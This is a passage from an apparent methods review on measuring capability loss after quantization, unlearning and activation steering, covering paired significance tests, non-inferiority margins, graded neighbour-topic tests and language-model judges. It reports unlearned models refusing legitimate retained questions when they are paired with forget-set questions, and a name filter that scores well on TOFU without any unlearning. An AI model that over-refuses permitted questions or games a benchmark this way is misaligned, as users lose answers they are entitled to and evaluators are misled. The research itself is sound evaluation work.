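Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) object in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that flips also occur when nobody has changed the model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the other requests in a batch. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, even at temperature zero, and a different token early in a solution can lead to a different answer.

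The table compares the original Llama 3.1 8B with other versions of it on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. In the table, b is the number of questions that only the original got right, and c is the number that only the other version got right. The p-value is the chance of losses at least this lopsided if the two versions were equally accurate.

| Version | Flip rate | b | c | Loss in points | p |
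|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Original, other hardware | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and its stored values | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.0000169 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The two 8-bit versions have nearly the same flip rate, but only one became less accurate. A rule that treats a 5% flip rate as damage would flag both, and a rule that ignores accuracy losses below 2 points would flag neither. Kübler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should check whether more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that accuracy can show this if evaluators compare the models question by question.

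The average flip rate also hides large differences between benchmarks. Of the 331 flips in the rerun, 328 came from MATH, where the model writes out a solution. MATH had a flip rate of 6.6%, and most of the other tests had no flips. Evaluators therefore need a separate baseline flip rate for each benchmark.

### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy. With N questions, the loss is (b − c)/N. If the intervention has left accuracy unchanged, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact one-sided McNemar test calculates the chance of at least b losses among n = b + c flips:

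p = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from b to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n flips. With 9 losses and 2 gains, p = (55 + 11 + 1)/2,048 = 0.033. At the conventional 5% threshold, an evaluator would conclude that the model got worse. The test is one-sided because it is designed to detect only losses. Testing for changes in both directions doubles the p-value.

For the damaged 8-bit version in the table, 1,241 of 2,283 flips were losses. If losses and gains were equally likely, we would expect about 1,142 losses with a standard deviation of 24, so the excess is about four standard deviations. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would make the loss much harder to detect. Its standard error would rise from 0.19 to about 0.44 points, because it would include the variation between easy and hard questions, which is the same for both models.

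Kübler and colleagues report that their tests can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points. Their example is an 8-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B, which had 453 losses and 395 gains among 20,282 questions (p = 0.025). "Confidently" seems too strong, because they tested 13 compressed versions and a harmless one could easily fall below the 5% threshold by chance. Still, the result shows that a benchmark suite of this size can detect drops far smaller than the 2 points that many developers would dismiss.

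### The smallest detectable loss

Before running an evaluation, a developer can estimate the smallest loss in accuracy it could detect. Each of the N questions scores 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for no flip, so the average score is the loss in accuracy. If the flip rate is f and losses and gains are nearly balanced, each score has a variance of about f, and the average has a standard error of about √(f/N).

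At the 5% level, a one-sided test reports damage when the observed loss exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Observed losses vary around the true one, so a true loss exactly at that threshold would go unnoticed half the time. To be found 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

smallest detectable loss ≈ 2.49 · √(f/N)

The table gives the result in percentage points. MMLU has 14,042 test questions and GSM8K has 1,319.

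| Flip rate | 14,042 questions | 1,319 questions | 500 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1.6 | – |
| 10% | 0.66 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 11.1 |

The empty cell marks a case where the formula gives a loss larger than the flip rate, which is impossible. With so few flips, the exact test sets the limit. In a one-sided test, five losses and no gains give p = 1/32, or 0.031, and four give 0.063, so fewer than five flips can never be significant. The two-sided test needs six. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies that limit to its own tests of AI agents, which had 60 tasks per benchmark. A method that truly improved 5% of the tasks would have produced a significant result only 7.9% of the time. Agentic benchmarks are often this small because each task is expensive to run.

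A lower flip rate makes the same difference easier to detect. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), one technique's 3.0-point gain was better evidence than another's 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the first technique changed fewer answers. Evaluators should therefore remove avoidable flips, for instance by averaging the scores of several sampled answers to each question. The scores are then fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen questions and checks how often the resulting loss is at least as large as the observed one.

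They also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions got the same score every time. Dropping these removed only 14% of the flips that 4-bit compression caused. Dropping such questions is risky when testing safety interventions, because a model that starts refusing can fail questions the original always got right.

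*ReSI* (2026), which introduces a safety-training method, reports "broadly retained" general abilities, based on a single run of each model. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 1.31 to 2.07 points in all four models. IFEval has 541 prompts. At a flip rate of 10%, the smallest loss that a comparison over that many scores can reliably detect is 3.4 points, and it would miss a true loss of 2 points more than half the time. *ReSI* scores each instruction separately, and some prompts contain several, so the smallest loss it can reliably detect is somewhat lower. None of the four falls would be convincing alone. But if the training had no effect, all four scores would fall only about one time in sixteen, so a small real loss is quite plausible.

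McNemar's test also doesn't account for differences between training runs, so it can show that a particular modified model got worse but can't by itself support a claim about the training method. Singh compared two 4-bit compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, repeating each comparison with five random samples of calibration text. In five of the eight, which method scored higher depended on the sample. A developer who recommends an unlearning method should therefore repeat the unlearning as well as the test.

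### "No significant difference" and "no damage"

Suppose that after a safety intervention, a model's answers to 110 questions on a 2,000-question test change from right to wrong, and 90 change from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 1 point and p is 0.09, so the developer reports no significant difference. The standard error is √200/2,000, or 0.71 points, and the upper 95% bound on the loss is 1 + 1.645 × 0.71 = 2.2 points. The data are compatible with both no damage and a 2-point loss.

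To support a claim of no meaningful damage, the developer needs a non-inferiority test. The developer first sets a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and the intervention passes only if the upper bound on the loss is below that margin. In the example, the intervention passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2.

A model can also be measurably worse and still pass. The damaged 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points, with an upper bound of 1.1. The loss is almost certainly real, but it is smaller than the 2-point margin. A good report therefore gives both the estimated loss and its upper bound, so that readers can apply a different margin.

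The margin should depend on how much the lost ability matters to users and how much safety the intervention adds. A loss of 2 points may be acceptable in trivia but not in medical dosage calculations. The margin should also be smaller on a multiple-choice test, because guessing hides part of the loss. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, because it is otherwise easy to choose one just above the observed loss.

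Noise is a poor basis for a margin. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, set its margin at 5 points in advance, partly because repeated training runs already differed by 3 to 4 points. This is far better than judging similarity by eye, which is the usual practice in unlearning research according to the paper. But noise determines how small a difference an experiment can detect, and a 5-point loss of ability may matter a great deal even if the experiment can't detect anything smaller.

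If the true loss is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

N = (2.49)² · f/m²

where m is the margin. For MMLU, Singh uses the median flip rate of 14% from the published comparisons and gets 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. GPQA, a much harder test, needs only 749 for a margin of 2 points because its median flip rate was 4.8%. If the intervention does cost 1 point, passing with a margin of 2 takes four times as many questions, because the test then has only 1 point of room.

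Singh presents these numbers for a two-sided equivalence test, which also has to rule out an improvement larger than the margin. They are too low for that test, which has only about a 60% chance of passing on both sides with 2,164 questions. An 80% chance would take about 3,000 questions. The formula is correct for a one-sided test of damage.

Few published comparisons meet such standards. In about 71% of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the data could neither detect a difference nor show that any difference was smaller than 2 points. Singh also audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a margin stated in advance.

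Failing a test of equivalence doesn't prove damage either. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared original and unlearned models on the retain set, with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No measure passed, and the paper concludes that unlearning had not restored the models to their original state. That conclusion is reasonable for the structure of English plots, where the average fell from 0.98 to 0.79. The result is inconclusive for the narrative voice of Dutch texts, where the average fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, well within the margin.

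### Many benchmarks at once

An evaluator who tests ten unaffected benchmarks at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the results are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% for ten tests. This raises the constant in the formula for the smallest detectable loss from 2.49 to 3.42. Holm's method controls false alarms equally well and detects more losses. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

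The undamaged 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.94 points lower on MATH, with 424 answers changing from right to wrong and 377 from wrong to right (p is about 0.05). This is weak evidence of damage to mathematics because MATH had the most lopsided result of six benchmarks, and Kübler and colleagues calculated that six unaffected benchmarks would produce one at least that lopsided 28% of the time.

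Adding up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks avoids the problem and works well when an intervention does a little harm everywhere, but it can miss damage to one ability. In another 8-bit version, the model lost 17 answers on GPQA and gained 4, while its score on the much larger MMLU-Pro rose slightly. The pooled test gave p = 0.21, while the test based on the most lopsided benchmark gave p = 0.014 after correcting for the choice among six. Kübler and colleagues recommend running both, along with Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values. Running all three tests at the 5% level can raise the overall false-alarm rate above 5%, to at most 15%.

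A claim of no meaningful damage on any of ten benchmarks requires every benchmark to pass its non-inferiority test. This makes a false claim less likely, even without a correction for multiple tests, but it also makes a true claim harder to establish. If the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about a 98% chance for each test, which takes roughly 2.2 times as many questions.

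All these formulas also assume that questions flip independently. If an intervention makes a model worse at chemistry, many chemistry questions fail together, and the test contains less information than its size suggests. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten. Even with 12,032 questions, the test could not reliably resolve four of the gaps, and this rose to six when the analysis allowed for questions from the same subject moving together.

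Testing each subject separately would show where the damage is, but only if the loss is much larger. MMLU's 57 subjects have an average of 246 questions each. At a flip rate of 10%, and with a Bonferroni correction for 57 tests, the smallest detectable loss in an average subject is about 8 points, compared with 0.66 points for MMLU as a whole. A developer who expects damage in a particular subject can detect a much smaller loss there by naming the subject in advance and writing more questions about it.

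## Finding knowledge lost around an unlearned topic

A typical evaluation of unlearning uses questions about the forget set to test whether the hazardous knowledge is gone, and a broad benchmark such as MMLU to test whether the rest survived. If the topic is anthrax weapons, neither contains many questions about ordinary bacteriology, vaccines or antibiotics. Damage is most likely in these subjects because the model draws on some of the same knowledge for them as for anthrax weapons.

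MMLU contains a few such questions, but they have little effect on the average. If unlearning lowers a model's score by 20 points on subjects that make up 2% of a benchmark, the total score falls by only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. That is less than the 0.66-point drop that a comparison on all of MMLU can reliably detect at a flip rate of 10%.

Something similar happened with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. Its developers published it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the developers' results, in which RMU lowered the model's overall MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1% but its virology score from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. This was damage, because WMDP lists virology among the subjects to retain. If MMLU's 57 subjects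 count equally, the drop in virology takes less than half a point off the average.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for making Llama 3 8B forget facts about famous people, and also tested the model on neighbouring facts that it should have kept. In the table, NPO is negative preference optimisation, and RULE and KARU use reinforcement learning. The first two columns measure overlap in wording with the correct answer, and the last shows accuracy.

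| Version of the model | Facts to forget | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| KARU | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 |

After RULE, the score on neighbouring facts was 26 points lower, but the MMLU score was unchanged. Some of the 26 points may be refusals, because RULE starts from a model trained to refuse questions about the forget set. The formats also differ, since the neighbouring questions need a written answer and MMLU needs only a letter. Either way, a developer who looked only at the first and last columns would have seen successful unlearning and no loss of other knowledge.

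### A curve instead of two scores

Questions at many distances from the forget set can fill this gap. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, define the ripple effect of an intervention on a target topic as

R(x) = average of U(original, c) − U(modified, c), over all topics c at distance x from the target

where U is a model's accuracy on questions about a topic. The result is a curve, not a single number. If R is 15 points next to the target and 1 point far away, the damage is local. If it is 8 points everywhere, the intervention has harmed the model in general.

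Rinberg and colleagues built their test from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Claude Sonnet 4 named the main topic of each question, such as *Bacillus anthracis* for a question about how anthrax produces its toxin, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, the researchers used embeddings to find the 1,000 closest English Wikipedia articles and rank them by closeness. Claude then extracted five to ten facts from each article and turned them into five questions with four options each. After removing duplicates, the researchers ran the original and modified models on the remaining 352,961 questions and plotted accuracy against distance from the topic.

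They measured distance by the cosine similarity of the embeddings and by rank in the search results. The same rank can mean different degrees of relatedness for different topics. The 400th article for influenza may still be closely related to it, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off topic. The search can also pick up the wrong sense of a word. For Agent Orange, the herbicide, it returned articles about an album and blood oranges.

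A bigger complication is that an article can be close to one target and far from another. An article that ranks 600th for anthrax might rank fifth for influenza, and the unlearning covered both. Rinberg and colleagues count its questions at both distances. Their test contains about 2.7 million question-distance pairs, and the average question appears in almost eight of them. This repetition can make the losses far from the target look larger than they are. Counting each question once, at its smallest distance from any target, would avoid the problem.

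They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using models that other researchers had already unlearned and whose MMLU scores had dropped only minimally. For all eight methods, accuracy fell most near the target. The effect further away is less clear, because the main text describes accuracy as recovering with distance for nearly all methods, while the conclusion reports "non-trivial accuracy drops on topics far from the unlearned target" for all eight.

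The captions and the appendix confirm the main text's version. Gradient difference, which makes forget-set text less probable and retain-set text more probable, caused steep losses at every distance. So did TAR, which also trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the topic, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance from the topic increased. With representation rerouting and PB&J, which both work on activations, accuracy on distant topics stayed close to the original model's. Whether unlearning damages knowledge far from the target therefore depends on the method.

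The damage also depends on the amount of training. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily over eight checkpoints, whereas with ELM it dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its forget-set score alone may pick one with unnecessary damage.

Accuracy also fell much more on the WMDP questions than on questions about the closest articles. Rinberg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concept mostly intact. That may be right, but WMDP tests expert knowledge, while the generated questions test facts from an encyclopaedia. Many developers would want a method to remove the expert knowledge and keep the encyclopaedic facts.

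To find out whether the curves depend on the model, the researchers repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The curves were nearly identical, so the researchers concluded that their shape depends on the unlearning method instead. The evidence for this is good in the case of ELM, which they ran on all three models. For RMU, the description of the experiments lists only Zephyr in addition to Llama, and there is no replication for the other six methods.

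They also paid 61 online workers for about 5,200 judgments of the test itself. When one topic was among the ten closest to the target and the other was distant, workers picked the closer one 85 to 97% of the time. When both were distant, such as one from ranks 100 to 250 and one beyond 500, workers did no better than chance. The distances are therefore reliable as broad bands but not as exact ranks. Workers answered 71 to 76% of the questions correctly with the extracted facts and 46 to 48% without them, and the questions' difficulty didn't change with distance. These results are reassuring, but about a quarter of the answers were wrong even with the facts on screen, and the workers saw only the easy part of the biology set.

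The uneven distribution of correct answers could directly affect the curves. The right answer is C in 44% of the questions and B in another 38%. Unlearning can change which letter a model tends to choose, as steering did with Phi-3 Mini, and this can change its score. A model with no relevant knowledge would score 44% by always choosing C but only 10% by always choosing A. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance doesn't matter for differences between models, since both answer the same questions, but this doesn't account for a change in letter preference. Shuffling the answer options removes the problem.

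### Harmless changes that expose damage

A question on a subject far from the forget set can also contain something that triggers the unlearning. Thaker and colleagues showed this in 2024 by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text used for unlearning. They left the right answer in place, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU version's accuracy fell by 28%, which must mean percentage points because the score ended up close to guessing.

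A second test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and asked about two authors at once, one to forget and one to retain. A model trained to decline questions about the forgotten authors often refused the whole request, although it answered the retained question well on its own. A model trained with gradient ascent, which looked weaker in the ordinary test, gave almost the same answers whether the questions were asked together or separately.

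TOFU made such failures easy to miss because its two sets of questions never overlap. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searched for the names of the authors to be forgotten and replaced any matching answer with a refusal. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget-set questions and none of the others, so it got a nearly perfect score without unlearning anything.

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up benchmark from the same group, combined forget and retain questions for four datasets and replaced wrong MMLU options with terms from a long list of keywords. With the keywords, the RMU version's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, but the scores of models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than 2 points, and most improved. So the weakness that Thaker and colleagues found seems specific to methods like RMU that scramble activations.

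The combined questions lowered scores for every method. On the Harry Potter dataset, the overlap between the gradient-ascent model's answer and the original model's answer to a retained question alone fell from 0.31 to 0.14 when a forget question came first. Hu and colleagues treat falls like this as poor retention. However, they don't report how much the original model's own answer changes when it gets both questions, and it would change somewhat. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from unlearning.

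Other researchers search for the damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes training a second language model with reinforcement learning to write varied prompts that the unlearned model answers badly, according to a language-model judge. This can find failures that nobody thought to test for. But a search for bad answers will find some in any model, so an evaluator has to run the original model on the same prompts, and the results can't show how common the failures are.

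*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on models that also process images, defines nearness by the form of an answer. It takes patterns from answers in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or a phrase like "fill A with B", and applies them to harmless topics. If an unlearned model can no longer explain how to fill a tyre with air, it may have lost a way of writing rather than a fact, and a search by topic would not find that loss.

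### Predicting which subjects will suffer

Running a graded test after every attempt takes time, so it would help to know in advance where to look for damage. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned them one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They measured damage on the forget set, on other passages from the same area, and on passages from the other nine areas. For every combination of model and algorithm, perplexity rose the most on the forget set and the least on passages from the other nine areas.

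For gradient ascent on Llama, they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages.

| Layer | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same area | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other areas | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Both measures rank the layers in the same order, but perplexity greatly exaggerates the damage far from the topic. It more than doubled on unrelated passages, while accuracy on them fell by only 2.9 points. The accuracy losses in the same area and in the others differ by just 0.7 points, which may be noise. Ten areas are also a very coarse division of Wikipedia, so a sharp loss among a topic's closest neighbours could disappear in the average for its area.

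Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. Their target was

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

If perplexity triples on the forget set and rises by a factor of 1.5 elsewhere, ρ is 0.405/1.099 = 0.37. A value near 0 means the unlearning was selective, and a value of 1 means perplexity rose by the same factor on both sets. The predictors used 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, their vocabulary and the distance between their average embeddings. That distance was the strongest single feature, and damage was greater when the sets were closer.

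The best of three predictors explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ on a subject area held out for the final test, depending on the model and algorithm. But the best predictor varied, and a developer couldn't have known beforehand which to trust. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three explained 75%, 50% and 26%. For UNDIAL, a gentler unlearning algorithm, on Llama, the paper reports a rank correlation of at least 0.86 in the text but 0.59 in a table for what seems to be the same test. If the lower value is right, the predictions are good enough for choosing which subjects to test first but not for skipping the tests. They also cover only damage relative to forgetting, so they can't forecast how many points a model will lose.

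MNEME, a tool from *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), compares a model's internal activations before and after the intervention. It runs the same 200 million tokens of general text through the original and modified models and trains a small network to represent both sets of activations with one list of features. If a feature contributes less in the modified model, the intervention has probably weakened it. A language model reads the passages that activate the feature most, describes what they have in common and assigns a subject. A cluster of weakened features about chemical reactions would suggest testing chemistry.

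Kassem and colleagues applied RMU to three models and compared the subjects MNEME named with the MMLU categories that were damaged. They report an accuracy of 92 to 98%, against 47% for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline because coin flips score about 50% however many categories are damaged. If 90% of the categories were damaged, naming all of them would score 90%. Another experiment in the paper suggests that this is a real concern. After fine-tuning on insecure code, every subject that the random guesses named on MMLU-Pro was affected, so naming every subject might have scored 100%. MNEME may still be useful for suggesting what to test, but this evidence doesn't show that it can distinguish damaged subjects from undamaged ones.

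### How much spread is unavoidable?

Some spread can be desirable. Rinberg and colleagues cite an argument by Barez and others that a model can rebuild a removed ability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so removing the ability completely would mean removing some of those pieces too. A developer worried about biological weapons might then want the model to lose some ordinary knowledge of how bacteria produce toxins. In an example from Hu and colleagues, it is unclear how a model should handle the question of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but Botox is botulinum toxin, a potential weapon.

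To separate these losses, evaluators can compare the modified model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Whatever the retrained model also loses results from removing the data, and any further loss comes from the unlearning method. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. They trained a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, removed half of the training images of couches, and compared several unlearning methods with retraining. The table gives accuracy in percent.

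| Model | All test images | Couches in the test images | Couches left in the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 72.1 | 49.6 | 99.7 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 32.0 | 74.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 31.0 | 66.6 |
| Local teacher distillation | 70.8 | 43.0 | 97.4 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images. The resulting model's overall accuracy was within 0.6 points of the retrained model's, but its accuracy on the new couches was 17.6 points lower. The retrained model recognised only half of the new couches. Some of that weakness may be due to the missing images, and a comparison with the original model would have counted that part as damage. Dolgova and Stich's method, local teacher distillation, came closer to the retrained model. It trains a small network on the remaining images that most resemble the deleted ones,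 then uses that network's predictions as new labels for the deleted images.

They also explain why the damage is local. In a linear model that unlearns one example x_f by gradient ascent, the extra error on a retained example x_q is approximately proportional to

(x_q · x_f)²

so an example with half the overlap suffers a quarter of the extra error. Language models are not linear, but Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in one: retained questions whose internal representations were closer to the forget set lost more.

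The retraining standard has two limits for safety work. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, although a developer can do it for facts added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU. Moonshot's filtered and unfiltered versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro come close to this comparison at full scale, because the company left the material out of the filtered version's training data. The more basic limit is that retraining excludes only certain documents, and the model might still infer the dangerous knowledge from others. A developer who wants that knowledge gone may have to accept a larger loss of surrounding knowledge than retraining would cause.

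### Building a small graded test

An evaluator can build a useful version of RippleBench in a few days. The first step is to list which topics the model should lose, which it should keep, and which are debatable. Questions on debatable topics, like the one about Botox, are worth asking, but their results belong in a separate column.

The evaluator then picks about 20 topics from the forget set and uses an embedding search to retrieve their neighbours from Wikipedia. The bands below follow the rank ranges that Rinberg and colleagues describe. There are gaps between the bands because the exact ranks are unreliable.

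| Band | Rank | Articles found for influenza B virus |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 1–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| Middle | 100–400 | Virus-like particles, herd immunity |
| Far | Above 500 | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

Each article goes into the band of its closest target. Someone who knows the subject should check the titles, remove articles that use a word in the wrong sense, and move articles that are in the wrong band. This check matters most for the middle band, which the online workers couldn't tell apart from the far one.

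A language model can draft the questions from the articles, and a person should check each answer against the text. The correct answers should be spread evenly over the four letters. Some questions should ask for a short written answer instead, because a model may still recognise a fact that it can no longer produce. The original model should find the three bands about equally hard, since a score of 30% in one band leaves little room to measure a drop. The evaluator can keep only the questions that the original model answers correctly, but should select them with one run and measure that model's score with another. If the same run is used for both, the original model scores 100%, and any answer the modified model gets wrong by chance looks like damage.

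With 300 questions per band and a flip rate of 10%, the test can reliably detect a loss of at least about 4.5 points in one band, or a difference of at least about 6.4 points between the near and far losses. Questions about the same article tend to fail together, so two questions on each of 150 articles are better than ten on each of 30.

Three more tests check for damage that doesn't depend on how close a question is to the unlearned topic. The evaluator can repeat the questions far from that topic with a forget-set term replacing one wrong option, ask some of them together with a forget-set question, and request harmless texts in the same form as the forget set's answers. The evaluator has to run all three tests on the original model too.

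Suppose that in the near band 45 answers change from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The net loss is 11 points with a standard error of 2.5, so the damage is real. In the far band, 16 losses and 13 gains give a net loss of 1 point, with an upper 95% bound of 4. The evaluator can report local damage and no clear sign of general damage, though a general loss of up to 4 points remains possible. The next step is to read the 45 lost answers, starting with any refusals.

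## Scoring free-form answers with a language model

A person can read 45 changed answers but not 45,000, so evaluators often use a language-model judge, a second model that scores or compares answers according to written instructions. A judge can assess explanations, plans and conversations, which have no single correct answer for a program to look for.

In absolute scoring, the judge gets a question, one answer and a rubric that explains what the scores mean, and returns a score. Evaluators often average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of using the most probable score. If the judge gives 40% to a score of 70, 40% to 80 and 20% to 90, the answer gets 78. The average can reflect changes too small to alter the most probable score.

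In pairwise comparison, the judge sees one answer from each model and picks the better one or declares a tie. The comparison is blinded if nothing shows which model wrote which answer and the order is random. An evaluator can use the same test as for flips to check whether losses outnumber wins. Pairwise comparison often detects small differences better than absolute scores do, because the judge doesn't have to apply a scale consistently across different questions. But it doesn't show how good either answer is, and two broken answers can tie. Absolute scores are more convenient for testing many steering strengths, since they show where quality starts to fall.

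### Text that breaks down while benchmarks hold steady

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of weak metrics under steering. The researchers steered the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (making up facts), humorous, passionate, and "loser", a defeatist who expects to fail. For each persona, each model answered 20 questions under ten system prompts, of which five asked for the persona and five were neutral. GPT-4.1-mini scored the 200 answers from 0 to 100 for the persona and, separately, for coherence, and the researchers averaged five such runs. They also measured MMLU and IFEval scores, and the original model's perplexity on the steered answers.

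The examples below are single answers from Qwen to a question about how to recycle household items. The system prompt had already asked for humour.

| Steering strength | Humour | Coherence | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | Usable advice with jokes |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | Advice buried in film references |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | Advice that trails off into fragments |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | Broken sentences, no advice |
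| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | Mostly the word "like" |

In this example, steering added at most three points of humour to what the prompt had achieved, and that cost 33 points of coherence.

MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths where the text had already broken down. Perplexity was a poor guide to coherence for Qwen. It rose about equally whether the researchers steered towards a persona or away from it, although coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they steered towards it. For Llama, perplexity rose mainly when they steered towards a persona and roughly followed the loss of coherence. IFEval scores fell modestly, and only at greater strengths than those at which coherence fell.

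Izawa and colleagues don't test why the metrics missed the collapse, but each miss has a plausible explanation. In the persona tests, they added the vector only to the answer's tokens. If they did the same for MMLU, the vector had little chance to affect the model before it chose a letter. Perplexity may have stayed low because the original model can easily predict another "like" after a long run of them. Counting repeated words would have flagged that answer without a judge.

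The judge's score is a narrow metric because the judge is instructed to ignore whether an answer is correct or logical, so a fluent wrong answer can score 100. The experiment shows that MMLU and perplexity can miss a collapse in writing, but it doesn't show how much mathematical or factual ability the steered models kept. People mostly agreed with the judge about which of two answers was more coherent, but the comparison covered only pairs with very different scores, so it provides little evidence about how well the judge detects the early stages of a decline.

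These personas also differ from typical safety settings, where a developer would steer away from evil or sycophancy. Coherence held up longer in that direction. Some models may tolerate steering better too. When Izawa and colleagues steered single attention layers in Gemma 3 12B, coherence didn't fall even at the strength that expressed the persona most.

The choice of metric can change which method looks least harmful. Izawa and colleagues propose limiting the damage by steering only three attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens, instead of the model's combined activations. In Qwen, this gave the best trade-off between persona and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons. When they amplified the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, steering the heads also did better on perplexity, but steering the combined activations sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores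 less.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also found a large loss of coherence when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to impersonating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored coherence at an average of 49.3 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviours. Its scores for relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

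These averages may overstate the damage at a sensible strength. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. The intended behaviour usually peaked at low or moderate strengths and then weakened, while coherence kept falling, nearly to zero at the highest strengths. If the averages cover all these strengths, they include many settings that no developer would choose. The comparison is also with a prompted model's answers, not the original model's ordinary ones.

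The scoring rule could also hide damage. Bas and Novak treated an answer as missing data if it was a refusal or if the judge put less than 25% of its probability on numbers. A modified model that refused half its questions and answered the rest well would still have a high average, so an evaluator should report how many answers have no score.

### Side effects at strengths that pass a perplexity check

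*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* largely avoids excessive steering strength. For each of its 67 behaviours, the researchers looked for the widest range of strengths at which every sampled answer passed two automatic checks. The original model's perplexity could rise by at most 20%, and a measure of unique content had to stay at 0.3 or higher, which excludes heavy repetition.

The researchers then generated about 128,000 answers from each of three models, using 96 prompts, five steering strengths and four samples at each strength. Gemma 4 31B scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The average slope measures how much steering one behaviour changes another.

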